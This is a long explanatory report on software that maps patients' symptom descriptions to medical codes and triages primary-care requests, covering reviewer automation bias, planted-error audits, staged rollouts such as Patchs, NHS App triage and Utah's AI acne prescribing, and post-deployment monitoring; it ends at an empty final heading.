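WHODrug Koda codes easy drug names on its own and leaves hard ones to people. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which maintains the WHODrug dictionary of medicines, built the tool using text matching, coding rules and a model trained on millions of reported drugs. For each entry, Koda selects a record with high certainty, suggests one or more records, or leaves the entry uncoded.

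In a test of the March 2021 version on 4.8 million drug entries from side-effect reports, Koda coded 89% with high certainty, compared with 61% for simple name matching. Its high-certainty codes agreed with the Centre's existing coding 97% of the time. Koda offered suggestions for another 6% of entries, and these included the reference record about three-quarters of the time. It left the remaining 5% uncoded, and nearly all of those had also needed manual coding before, so Koda was good at identifying hard entries.

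At that scale, the 3% disagreement amounts to about 129,000 codes in which Koda was confident. Experts who examined 200 of them judged Koda's code at least as good as the existing one in over 90% of cases, so perhaps 13,000 or fewer were worse. The experts saw only the fields Koda had used, not the full report, so they may have missed some errors. The test also left out invalid drug names, so it can't show whether Koda would have declined to code them.

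Another part of the test shows that Koda can still code confidently with less information. It used 2,124 ambiguous drug names that Koda had coded confidently using the country, the reason for treatment and how the patient took the drug. Without those details, Koda downgraded 246 codes to suggestions. In another 81 cases it still coded confidently but chose a different record, although 78 of those records had the same active substance as the original choice.

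These results are old, but companies still use Koda. Veeva added it to its drug-safety software in 2026 to fill in missing product identifiers. Drug names are much easier to code than symptoms because most match a dictionary entry exactly, so a practice shouldn't expect to automate 89% of its patients' complaints.

Terms that software does not map may need more than one reviewer. *Developing a SNOMED CT–Based Value Set to Document Symptoms and Diagnoses* describes a project in which software mapped 522 of 827 terms and two people accepted all of those mappings. They then coded the other 305 terms by hand and disagreed on 139, which they settled by discussion.

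### PatientsLikeMe

*Validating a Framework for Coding Patient-Reported Health Information* (Brajovic, Blaser and colleagues, 2018) describes how patients did part of the coding themselves on PatientsLikeMe, a website where people record and share their health experiences. As a patient typed a symptom, the site suggested matching entries from its own list of patient-friendly terms. The patient could choose one or request a new one. A medical professional reviewed each request and either merged it with an existing entry or created a new entry, with a plain description and codes from standard terminologies. The site told the patient about any change, and the patient could reject it and keep the original wording.

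This arrangement saves work because staff review a new expression once and later patients can reuse the entry. But a mistake in an entry affects every patient who chooses it. The site's entry for "nausea and vomiting" had a code for vomiting only, so the coded data omitted nausea for everyone who chose it. The site retired the entry after the study.

An FDA expert reviewed the MedDRA codes for symptoms and side effects that American patients had entered between January 2013 and September 2015. The expert judged 3,140 of 3,234 codes (97.1%) appropriate. Of the other 94 codes, 45 were incorrect, 38 missed part of what the patient wrote, and 11 came from an outdated version of MedDRA. One patient had written about stumbling, falling, slow thinking and poor memory, and the coding left out the falls, which matter for safety.

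The 97.1% is probably slightly too high, because the expert saw the site's code before judging it and the figure excludes 95 entries that the expert couldn't assess. Counting all of those codes as wrong would lower the result to 94.3%. The study compared codes with patients' short entries in a symptom field, so it does not show how well the method would work on a long message to a practice.

### Asking patients to confirm

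The 95 excluded entries show why it helps to ask patients what they meant. One patient wrote "Shocked by electricity house". The site's staff asked, learned that the patient meant seizures, and coded the entry accordingly. Another patient's "loss of blood" turned out to be rectal bleeding. A clinician checking the mappings could not have worked out either meaning from the words alone.

But patients can confirm only what they understand. Someone who wrote "itchy" may not recognize "pruritus", so the screen should show "itching" beside their original words. A plain label can also hide a coding error. PatientsLikeMe coded "irrational emotions" to a MedDRA term that is classified under "antisocial behavior". The patient would have seen only the site's own label, "Irrational emotions", and had no reason to object. The site's coders probably had not seen the broader term either, because their screen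 did not display it.

Patients are well placed to check whether the tool has correctly identified their complaint, who had the illness and when it began, although they may approve an error that matches their own guess. Clinicians or trained coders have to check the choice of code.

A sensible rule for the practice's form is that a patient's answer can make a request more urgent at once but can't make it less urgent without a clinician's agreement. If the patient adds "tight chest" to the list, the red-flag rule should trigger an alert immediately. If they delete it, a clinician should still see the original message. The alert also shouldn't wait for the patient to confirm, because a frightened patient may close the page first.

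### Should a clinician check everything?

Checking every mapping avoids having to trust a confidence score, but in the example it would take one clinician 500 minutes a day, longer than an eight-hour shift. If no mapping took effect until someone approved it, an urgent request could wait behind hundreds of routine ones. The reviewer would also see 19 correct mappings for every wrong one, and reviewers tend to become less attentive when errors are rare.

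In the study by Lee and colleagues, the software's first choice matched one of the reference concepts for 70.1% of phrases. When people reviewed its suggestions for every phrase, 86.8% matched, slightly more than the 83.7% they achieved without the software. Full review removed more than half of the mismatches but left about 13% of phrases unmatched. Some of those may have been valid alternatives, because many phrases had more than one defensible coding and the reviewers agreed with each other less when they used the software.

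The study used an older model, GPT-4 Turbo. The reviewers always coded without the software first and with it about four months later, so practice could explain some of the small gain over unaided coding. Practice less easily explains the much larger gain over the software alone.

The objection that checking takes too much time is weaker in a medical practice than in a drug-safety database with millions of entries, because a clinician has to read each patient's request anyway. Checking four codes beside a message they are already reading takes much less time than opening four separate review tasks. The practice can also avoid most of the delay by letting the tool move a request up the queue immediately but requiring a clinician's approval to move one down.

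Reviewers' inattention is a more serious problem. Selecting mappings for review reduces it but doesn't eliminate it, because most of the selected mappings are still correct (165 of the 200 least certain ones in the example). A practice that stops reviewing every mapping also accepts the high-confidence errors that its rules miss. If the tool sorts requests by urgency, the practice can reasonably start by having a clinician read every message beside its codes, and move to selected checks only when it knows from its own results which errors would then get through.

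## Making sure the clinician's check catches errors

A clinician's review is itself a test, and it has a miss rate. In the earlier example, a tool makes 1,000 mappings a day, 50 of them wrong, and the 200 mappings sent for review include 35 of the errors. If the clinician catches 60% of those 35, 14 get through. Together with the 15 errors that nobody reviewed, 29 of the 50 reach use. In general,

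errors that reach use = E × (1 − s × d)

where E is the number of errors, s is the share of them that reviewers see, and d is the share of those that they catch. Here that is 50 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.6) = 29. Raising the catch rate to 80% would leave 22. Doubling the review to 400 mappings, which include 43 of the errors, would leave about 24 at the old catch rate and cost another 100 minutes a day. A practice should therefore find out how well its reviewers catch errors before it gives them more to review.

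Reviewers miss errors partly because of automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research that separates errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem that the software did not flag. In the chest message, a clinician would make an error of commission by approving "heartburn, present" when the patient only guessed at heartburn, and an error of omission by failing to notice that the tight chest has no code.

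A more accurate tool can make clinicians worse at catching its errors. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* points out that people check highly accurate automation less. Suppose an update cuts the errors in the review queue from 35 to 20, but the clinician, who now sees fewer errors, catches only 40% of them instead of 60%. Twelve errors would get through, just two fewer than before.

### Physicians checking drafted replies

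The best-known recent test of how well clinicians catch errors used AI-drafted replies to patients, not codes. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes the study, by Biro and colleagues (2025). In a simulation, 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites around Baltimore and Washington received 18 patient messages, each with a drafted reply to edit and send. Four drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them: a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic ketoacidosis mistaken for a stomach bug.

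Only one of the 20 physicians corrected all four errors. At least 13 missed each error, and on average a physician missed two-thirds of them. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Afterwards, 95% called the drafts helpful, 90% trusted them and 75% considered them safe.

These figures also imply that at least a fifth of the physicians edited each faulty draft but left the error in, so an edit does not prove that someone checked the facts.

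Biro and colleagues suggest that physicians became less vigilant because most drafts were fine. Errors were about as common in their simulation (22% of drafts) as in the example's review queue (17.5% of mappings). The simulation had no group writing replies from scratch, so we can't tell how many physicians would have missed the ketoacidosis without a draft. With only 20 participants, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%, compared with the observed 65%. If a practice's reviewers caught only a third of the wrong mappings they saw, 38 of the day's 50 errors would end up in use.

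An older experiment, which Mass General Brigham described in 2024, compared edited drafts with replies that the same physicians had written themselves. GPT-4 generated 100 scenarios about cancer patients, each with a question. Six radiation oncologists answered the questions, then reviewed and edited GPT-4's answers. They judged that 7.1% of GPT-4's answers could put the patient at risk if sent unedited, and 0.6% could risk death, mostly because the answers lacked advice to get care urgently.

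The edited replies were closer in length and content to GPT-4's drafts than to the replies physicians wrote themselves. The physicians may have kept the extra material because they found it useful. Still, a clinician who starts from a tool's codes may also produce a different record from one who starts from the patient's message.

Drafts have improved since then. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated replies from two newer systems higher than drafts from Epic, a large supplier of health record software. The newer systems improved more on completeness and empathy than on correctness, and clinicians still had concerns about some of the advice.

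Editing drafted replies to patients also takes effort. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) drew on 146,000 portal conversations from a rural US health system, using most of them to train models, and tested drafts on several hundred messages. The study estimated edits with software that compared each draft with a reply a clinician had written, and did not observe clinicians editing. It estimated that the best models would cut edits by 25% to 26%, and that using another clinician's reply as the draft would cut them by 24%. Much of the editing therefore reflects differences between clinicians rather than mistakes.

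The drafts also tended to leave out questions. Without special training or prompting, small models asked about symptoms in 2% of replies, compared with 36% for clinicians. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (July 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea who was taking a drug for acid reflux. The draft suggested she might need to adjust her diet, but the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Tim Burdick, a physician who worked on the study, guesses that clinicians would need to edit less than 30% of a draft for it to help substantially. The researchers have not yet measured how long editing takes. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots nearly always had to edit the drafts, and that measured time savings were inconsistent.

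Checking a code could be easier than checking a reply, because the clinician only compares a few words with a short label. But errors in a code could also be harder to notice, because it contains no advice that might seem dangerous. For example, if a patient reports a tight chest, a reply recommending an antacid is more obviously wrong than the code "heartburn".

### People checking suggested codes

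In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021), 18 participants (four medical graduates and 14 medical students) marked mentions in hospital notes and mapped them to UMLS concepts. In one stage, most participants worked from notes in which software had already filled in about three-quarters of the mappings, and 15% of these prefilled mappings had the wrong concept.

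The median participant accepted 17% of the wrong concepts, a much lower miss rate than in the study by Biro and colleagues. But individuals varied widely: one accepted 8% and another 58%. These rates were not related to how well people had coded before they saw such suggestions. Many participants missed some of the same errors. For a patient with a persistent cough, for example, ten accepted "persistence", a concept that means mental perseverance.

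Omissions were a bigger problem. Participants who saw the software's suggestions marked a median of 58% of the mentions it had missed, compared with 74% for those who worked without suggestions. Yet everyone given suggestions said afterwards that they had made the remaining mentions easier to find, so a practice can't rely on reviewers' own accounts of how thoroughly they check. This matters for the chest message, where the most dangerous error is a mention that the tool missed.

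The participants were mostly students, clinicians wrote the notes, and mistakes had no consequences. But evidence from real care is similar. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a machine's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary drugs.

In the study by Lee and colleagues described earlier, people reviewing the software's suggestions removed a net 56% of its mismatches, which gives another rough catch rate, close to the 60% assumed in the example.

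Suggesting codes may do more to save time than to prevent errors. *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* (Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial in which 15 people experienced in coding assigned diagnosis codes to hospital summaries, with and without a list of five to seven suggestions. The list saved about two minutes on each long summary but no significant time on short ones. Accuracy rose from 62% to 67% on long summaries and from 60% to 70% on short ones, but both gains could have been due to chance. The trial did not measure how often people accepted a wrong suggestion.

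### What clinicians' edits reveal

*Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* suggests that it is hard to judge reviewers from records of the changes they make. It compares AI drafts of clinic notes, based on recorded conversations with patients, with the versions that clinicians finalized. The data cover 71,173 pairs of note sections from the University of California, Irvine.

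Clinicians mostly shortened the drafts, cutting the number of lay terms by 28% and clinical terms by 29%. They directly swapped a lay term for its clinical equivalent, such as "sugar" for "glucose" or "brittle bones" for "osteoporosis", in only 5.8% of sections, and these swaps made up 1.2% of lay-term deletions. The method counted only swaps listed in its dictionary, so it would have missed other rewording.

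The study did not judge whether the changes were right. In 11 sections, "vaccine" replaced "flu shot", which may have lost the detail that the vaccine was for flu. Four of the 207 clinicians with enough notes to analyze left the terminology unchanged in every section, and it is unclear from the data whether their drafts were good or they hadn't checked them. To measure what share of errors clinicians catch, a practice needs to know where the errors are.

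### Designing the review screen

The table lists measures a practice could take and how strong the evidence is for using them to check codes.

| Measure | Use on the chest message | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Show the patient's words beside each concept | Display the whole message, with the mapped words highlighted | One small test with coders, which also changed the model |
| Show alternatives | Offer "tight chest", "chest pain", a search box and "none of these" | Tested on hospital notes; can backfire if the right concept is missing |
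| Decide before seeing the suggestion | Ask the clinician how urgent the message is, then show the codes | Tested in other medical tasks, not in coding |
| Insert known errors | Show an old message with the tight chest left uncoded | Proposal only |
| Limit workload | Cap the length of each review session | Proposal only; no tested limit for this task |
| Train reviewers | Teach them the tool's own common errors | General training has had little success; this version is a proposal |

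*MKE-Coder* (2025) tested showing source text alongside suggested codes, with two novice and two intermediate coders working on 100 Chinese hospital records. When given suggested codes with supporting sentences, novices were about 7% more accurate and 26% faster than when given another model's codes alone. Intermediate coders gained about 3% in accuracy and 33% in speed. The codes with supporting sentences also came from a more accurate model, so the sentences may not explain the gains.

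Supporting text can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where they judged that no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where they judged that one did. The sources may not have caused the whole difference, since a more plausible wrong answer may also have seemed better supported.

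The chest message carries the same risk. It contains the word "heartburn", so highlighting that word makes "heartburn, present" look well founded. The screen should highlight "probably just heartburn" instead, and the highlights for the other labels should include "No" and "My dad". The screen also has to display the whole message so that the clinician can look for codes the software missed. *Opportunities and challenges in automated coding of electronic health records* describes output that lists each code with its source text, but such a list has no entry for a missed code.

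Longer explanations may not help clinicians catch errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. A few highlighted words probably make checking easier than a paragraph of reasons written by an LLM does.

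Suggesting alternatives helps if the right concept is among them. In another stage of their study, Levy and colleagues gave participants ten suggestions for each mention but secretly removed the right concept from some lists. Participants often settled for a related concept or decided that none existed. They correctly mapped 53% of the affected mentions, compared with 76% for participants who had the full list or no list at all. The tool therefore needs a search box. Levy and colleagues also flagged low-confidence mappings, but participants largely ignored the flags.

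Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that deciding before seeing the suggestion reduces over-reliance. However, some over-reliance remains. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in a sample before seeing AI advice. In 560 assessments, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment 38 times, and correct advice led them to fix an error 29 times. Physicians in Chanda's study also answered first, but there the AI's answers led to 110 corrections and 23 new errors. The effect of the advice therefore depends heavily on its quality.

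Coding every message from scratch would use up most of the time the tool saves. Instead, before the codes appear, the practice could ask the clinician only how urgent the message is. If the clinician chooses "urgent" but the tool has placed the message in the routine queue, the system should show the conflict and treat the message as urgent until someone resolves it.

### Measuring the reviewers

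Planting known errors would give the practice its own catch rate. Levy and colleagues propose this, along with telling reviewers when they accept a planted error, but they did not test it. Suppose the practice plants two errors each working day, which makes 100 in ten weeks, and reviewers catch 60. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 69%. The practice can then estimate how many real errors the reviewers saw:

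real errors seen ≈ real errors caught / share of planted errors caught

If reviewers caught 60% of the planted errors and 21 real errors in a day, there were probably about 35 real errors (21 / 0.6), of which they missed 14. This estimate works only if planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. A code for a broken leg in a message about a cough would be too easy to spot. Better choices are errors the tool has made before, including missed mentions and a relative's illness assigned to the patient.

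Planted errors must never affect a real request. The safest way to test reviewers is to use old messages with identifying details removed, in a separate test inbox like the one described in *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI*. Reviewers may be more careful there than in live work, so the test could overstate how many errors they normally catch. Mixing test messages into the live queue would be more realistic, but the software would have to keep them out of patients' records and block any replies to them.

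The practice should tell staff that it plants errors and that the results will not count against them. Chomutare and colleagues had trouble recruiting coders, partly because some apparently saw the trial as a judgment on their everyday work.

The same data could help set a workload limit. If reviewers catch 70% of planted errors in the first half hour and 50% in the last, the sessions are too long. Published workloads are a poor guide. *Automated clinical coding* reports that coders in Scotland's health service usually handle about 60 cases a day, but nobody set that number by measuring missed errors. Time pressure can also make reviewers' mistakes worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, wrong advice overturned correct judgments about as often with time pressure as without it, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth under pressure.

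Training alone is unlikely to ensure that clinicians catch errors. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports little success from teaching people about automation bias, prompting them to verify or exposing them to the software's failures. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a trial in which wrong AI advice misled even physicians trained in how AI works. Planted errors are therefore more useful for measuring how well reviewers catch mistakes than for correcting automation bias.

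### Who should review

A physician, a nurse and a trained coder will probably miss different errors. The table's entries are judgments based on the work each usually does, because direct comparisons of the three on patients' messages seem to be lacking.

| Reviewer | Likely to notice | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | Chest tightness and a father's early heart attack together need prompt assessment | A retired code, or a concept slightly broader than the patient's words |
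| Triage nurse | The message does not say whether the patient is short of breath | The same coding details |
| Trained coder | The tool has used a family-history concept where the practice's rules call for a label | An uncoded phrase that is clinically important |

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often. But in Levy's study, the participants who coded best unaided were no less likely to accept bad suggestions, so a practice should measure the share of errors each reviewer catches rather than assume it from seniority.

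Trained coders make mistakes too. *Automated clinical coding* puts the average accuracy of coding in the UK at about 83%, with individual studies ranging from 50% to 98%. In Scandinavia, junior doctors often do the coding and medical secretaries check it. Chomutare and colleagues cite an official Swedish finding that 22% of main diagnoses in hospital cancer care were wrong. These figures come from different records and standards, so they don't show which profession codes better.

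Two reviewers who each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84% if their misses were unrelated, leaving about six of the 35 errors in the queue uncaught, compared with 14 for one reviewer. But their misses will overlap, as they did with "persistence". The overlap should be smaller if the second reviewer works from the patient's message without seeing the tool's codes or the first reviewer's answers.

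Software could also check for errors alongside the clinician. *One note in three* (2026) cites a vendor's study of AI-written clinical notes in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of the notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. The vendor has an interest in that result, and some of the extra errors may be false alarms, so a clinician would need to check a sample of them.

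When a message from the practice's online form needs prompt review, a physician or triage nurse should read it and decide how urgent it is. A trained coder can check the chosen concepts later, since correcting a near-duplicate code for chest tightness can wait until the afternoon. If the coder finds an uncoded symptom, they should send the message straight back to a clinician, even if someone has already approved it.

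## Releasing the tool in stages and watching it in use

A tool that passes every test on old messages can still fail as soon as it is in use, perhaps because the live form cuts long messages short or because patients have started using a new word. A practice should therefore first run the tool without letting it affect care, then give it more influence in stages.

### Four stages

The limits in this table are examples, and each practice has to set its own.

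| Stage | What happens | What to show before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | The tool codes live requests, but patients and staff never see the output | No misses in about 300 red-flag mentions; every code valid; no lost or shortened messages |
| Every case reviewed | A clinician reads each message beside its codes; the tool can move a request up the queue but not down | Reviewers catch an agreed share of planted errors; urgent requests wait no longer than before |
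| Selected review | A clinician checks uncertain mappings and those that the practice's rules pick out | Audits put the error rate in unreviewed mappings below an agreed limit |
| Wider use with audit | More practices or patient groups use the tool | Each new site completes its own short silent trial, and audits continue |

In a *silent trial*, the tool codes patients' messages but staff don't see the codes, so a wrong mapping can't change anyone's care. Clinicians code a sample of the same messages without seeing the tool's output, as they did for the reference coding. The trial tests the tool on current wording and in the practice's real computer systems, but it can't show how staff will react to the codes.

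A practice with 400 red-flag mentions a year would need nine months to collect 300. Ten similar practices could do it in about four weeks, so it makes sense for a supplier to organize the trial across several sites. If a stage reaches its planned end with only 80 red-flag mentions, the practice should extend that stage.

The tool will sometimes be right when staff are wrong. If it finds chest tightness in a request that staff have marked routine, withholding that result could harm the patient. A clinician who isn't sorting requests that day should read all such conflicts within hours and step in where necessary. The practice should log each intervention, because it means the trial affected care.

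### Patchs in English general practice

Spectra Analytics launched Patchs, an online request system, in 2020. Its optional AI triage feature labels a request as an emergency (the patient could come to harm within 24 hours), urgent (within 48 hours) or routine. It predicts the label from the patient's text, age and sex, and the type of request. It might never assign a code to an individual symptom, so studies of Patchs are evidence about triage and staged release, not about mapping.

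*Evaluating the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Triage in Online Consultations* (Brown, Peek and Kontopantelis, 2024) describes how a company developed an AI triage feature and how the researchers planned to test it. The company trained the first model on 43,998 requests to 52 practices, treating staff's urgency flags as the correct answers. The model identified 84% of the urgent and emergency requests in a held-back test set, and 94% of those among 19,805 new requests to 14 early-adopter practices in 2021. If staff at those practices saw the tool's label before choosing their own, some of the improvement may reflect staff leaving that label unchanged.

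The trial compares at least 20 practices that get the AI feature with at least 20 that continue without it, over 12 months. The researchers assign practices at random, and the company doesn't contact the comparison practices until the end, because disappointed practices might stop using Patchs. The main outcome is the share of urgent and emergency requests that staff don't complete on time, which means within 48 hours for urgent requests and 24 hours for emergencies. In earlier data, 6.5% of requests were urgent or emergencies, and about a quarter of those were late.

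The trial also includes a silent trial. The researchers will obtain the AI's predictions for requests to the comparison practices, where staff never see them, and compare them with what staff decided. This tests accuracy better than the comparison in the practices using the AI, where a label counts as correct if staff leave it unchanged, even if the receptionist didn't check it.

The main outcome has a similar weakness. In the comparison practices, a request is urgent only if staff mark it so. In the others, it is also urgent if the AI says so and staff leave the label alone. An invented example shows how this could produce an apparent benefit:

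| | Urgent requests | Late | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the AI | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| With the AI: equally urgent requests | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| With the AI: routine requests wrongly labeled urgent | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| With the AI: total | 150 | 30 | 20% |

In this case, the share of late requests falls by five percentage points even though nobody with an urgent problem gets help sooner. Five points is the smallest change that the patients and clinicians consulted thought meaningful. The researchers also plan an analysis that defines urgency by the AI's predictions in both groups. That analysis should help to expose this effect, and it deserves as much attention as the main result.

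A disappointing result would also need careful interpretation, because the trial could miss a real effect. In the researchers' simulations, a trial of this size has only a 53% to 72% chance of detecting one if practices differ moderately from one another.

Canceled requests are another concern. When the AI predicts that a request is routine, Patchs may show the patient self-help advice. A patient who accepts the advice can cancel the request, which then goes to a separate folder instead of the practice's inbox. If the prediction was wrong, staff may never read the request. The main analysis assumes that patients who canceled after such advice suffered no delay, though a second analysis excludes them. A practice using any tool with this feature should have a clinician read the canceled requests every day, at least during the first two stages.

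Brown is the part-time chief medical officer of Spectra Analytics and owns shares in the company. Brown also co-wrote Alamoudi and colleagues' article on the safety of AI triage. To limit the conflict, the trial has co-investigators without ties to the company, a protocol published in advance and an independent steering committee. Results are not yet available. ISRCTN's *AI triage in general practice*, the trial's registry entry, lists it as ongoing and no longer recruiting, but the entry dates from November 2024.

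A second study, described in the University of Manchester's *Improving the Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Triage in Primary Care*, follows the stages more closely. It will last four years and is expected to include 226,821 patients. The researchers will build new versions of the triage model using four methods, ranging from simple regression to an LLM. They will run the best versions in the background on new requests to practices that have the AI switched off. The company will then update the model at practices that already use it, and the researchers will measure how often staff and patients agree with the new predictions.

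Comparing the last two steps could show how much seeing a prediction sways staff. Suppose staff agree with 85% of predictions they can't see and 95% of those they can. Some of that gap could come from differences between the practices, but much of it would probably come from staff accepting the label in front of them. The registry lists the study as enrolling, and no results have been published yet.

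The study's July 2025 protocol, *Improving the Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Triage in Primary Care* (2025), no longer allows patients' messages to be shared with the research team. This protects privacy, but the researchers will probably need the company to tell them which wordings caused an error.

OneAdvanced's *GP Triage*, a sales page for Patchs, advertises twice-as-fast responses to urgent requests and a 43% cut in doctors' triage workload. The randomized trial measures delays and workload, so buyers should treat those figures as advertising until its results are published.

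*Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence vs General Practitioners Decision-Making in Same-Day Appointments Triage*, another English study, compared a different product, Visiba Triage, with GPs' judgments. The tool and the GPs gave the same rating on an eight-level urgency scale to 83.7% of 649 patients (kappa 0.69). The tool more often rated a request too urgent than not urgent enough, and no request it rated non-urgent was an emergency. But it could only make that error on patients who had emergencies. If there were 20 among the 649, missing none of them would still be consistent with a true miss rate as high as about 14%.

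### Triage in the NHS App

England is rolling out a national tool faster than the evidence seems to support. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* announced in July 2026 that AI triage in the NHS App would reach more than 200,000 patients within 12 months and all the app's users by April 2028. The tool asks patients adaptive questions, then either directs them to a service or gives clinicians information for setting priorities. The announcement cites a trial at one Sussex practice with 23,000 patients, where 29% fewer people queued by phone.

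A shorter phone queue is not evidence that the tool caught the urgent cases, and the figure comes from the organization running the rollout. I found no independent measurements of the tool's accuracy, of harm to patients, or of how the tool performs without clinicians.

In the Sussex trial, a clinician reviewed the tool's summary before the practice contacted the patient, according to HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026). UKNIP's *Health Secretary Defends NHS AI Triage Rollout to 200000 Patients* reports that clinicians review all the tool's advice during the trial and can override it. If the national version sends some patients straight to a pharmacy or self-care, it will do something the trial did not test. Tim Horton of the Health Foundation, a think tank, told Pulse Today (2026) that important questions remain about safeguards for AI across the health service.

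*The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a nine-month independent evaluation, now under way, by the University of Oxford and RAND Europe, a research institute. The researchers will review the literature, interview patients and experts, follow practice staff at work, and hold workshops on what good AI triage would look like, including in the NHS App. They also plan a framework that local services could use to monitor these tools and decide whether to keep using them.

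The study should finish by the end of January 2027, while the rollout to the first 200,000 patients is still under way. It will explain how practices use such tools, but it is not designed to measure how many urgent cases a tool misses. According to its July 2026 protocol, evidence on AI triage at patients' first point of contact is limited, and people still make the final decisions. Discussions with 20 clinicians, policymakers and industry figures did not settle who would be liable if an autonomous system made a mistake.

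### Utah's acne prescriptions

Physician review of an acne-prescribing app in Utah decreases in stages. Since October 5, 2026, the app, from the company Nolla Health, has chosen treatments from a short list of creams and gels, which is a different task from mapping patients' words to concepts. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a physician approves the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out and reviews those for the next 400 afterwards. After that, a physician checks only a sample. HealthDay reports a monthly check of at least 10%, while KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* reports a weekly sample.

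By the rule of three, a tool that makes no errors in 100 patients could still have a true error rate as high as about 3%, and one that makes none in 500 could have a rate as high as about 0.6%. That may be acceptable for acne creams, which mostly cause redness, dryness or peeling. The same schedule would be far too short for a practice's request form. If 6.5% of requests are urgent, as in the Patchs data, the first 100 include six or seven urgent ones. Even if the tool caught all of them, it could still miss more than a third of urgent requests in the long run.

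The later samples also often miss rare errors. If the app wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and a physician checked 100 of them, a 1% error rate would go unnoticed in 37% of months.

The number of patients seen is a poor basis for reducing review, because a tool can reach its 100th patient however badly it performs. The Utah Department of Commerce describes another pilot that requires over 98% agreement on 250 requests checked beforehand, then over 99% on the next 1,000 checked afterwards. Four disagreements in the first 250 would meet the 98% standard, though the true disagreement rate could still be as high as 4%. According to HealthDay, two further pilots need regulators' written approval before they reduce human oversight.

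Early results from an older Utah pilot show why full review should come first. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended in the first five months, and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. Because physicians reviewed every recommendation, they could request this information before a prescription was renewed.

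### What to monitor

New slang and new illnesses often show up first as words the tool leaves unmapped, or as a sudden rise in one unlikely concept. Each week, the practice could list the most common unmapped phrases and the concepts whose counts have changed most, and a clinician could read some of the messages they came from.

Accuracy can also fall when the patients change. If a practice takes over a neighboring clinic with many Polish speakers, the tool may make more errors even if the software hasn't changed. The practice should track patients' ages and languages, and check results for each group. Alamoudi and colleagues describe an illustrative scheme that calls for an investigation when the tool catches fewer than 80% of urgent cases in any group.

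New terminology releases retire some codes and add others. If a red-flag rule uses a retired code for a tight chest and the tool starts returning its replacement, the rule will stop working without warning. Software can compare every code in the practice's rules with each new release before staff install it.

Override rates, the share of mappings that clinicians change, are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Suppose the rate falls from 8% in March to 3% in June. The tool may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped looking closely. Planting known errors among the mappings can help show which happened. If reviewers still catch 60% of them, the tool has probably improved, but if they now catch only 25%, the practice has a problem with its reviews.

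Audits cover the mappings that nobody reviewed. In the earlier example, auditing 50 of these mappings a day would find about two errors in a five-day week. Six or more errors would occur by chance in only about one week a year, so six is a reasonable trigger for an investigation. If the error rate tripled, about 63% of weeks would reach that trigger.

Incident reports can reveal faults that audits weren't designed to find, but staff don't report many of the problems they see, so a month without reports is weak evidence of safety. Staff could report problems more easily if each mapping had a button beside it that sent the patient's message and the codes to the safety lead.

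The most useful check for missed urgent cases is to compare requests with what happened next. Each month, the practice could list patients who went to hospital as an emergency within 48 hours of a request that the tool placed in the routine queue, and have a clinician read each request. Some patients will have developed a new problem, and others will have left out the key symptom. In the remaining cases, the clinician may find a mapping error that reviewers and auditors both missed. For cancer and other slower diseases, the practice needs to look back over months.

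This check can't find patients who recovered despite a delay or sought care elsewhere. The Patchs trial will also use hospital data, but it links the data to practices rather than individual patients, so it can show whether emergency visits rose at practices using the AI, but not whether a particular wrong label sent someone to hospital. A practice can connect a wrong label to a hospital visit because it holds its patients' records.

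Messages to patients can fill some of the gaps. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that Nolla's patients have weekly check-ins and go to a clinician if they don't improve. A practice could similarly ask a sample of patients, two days after a routine request, whether they have got worse or needed urgent care.

### Who can stop the tool

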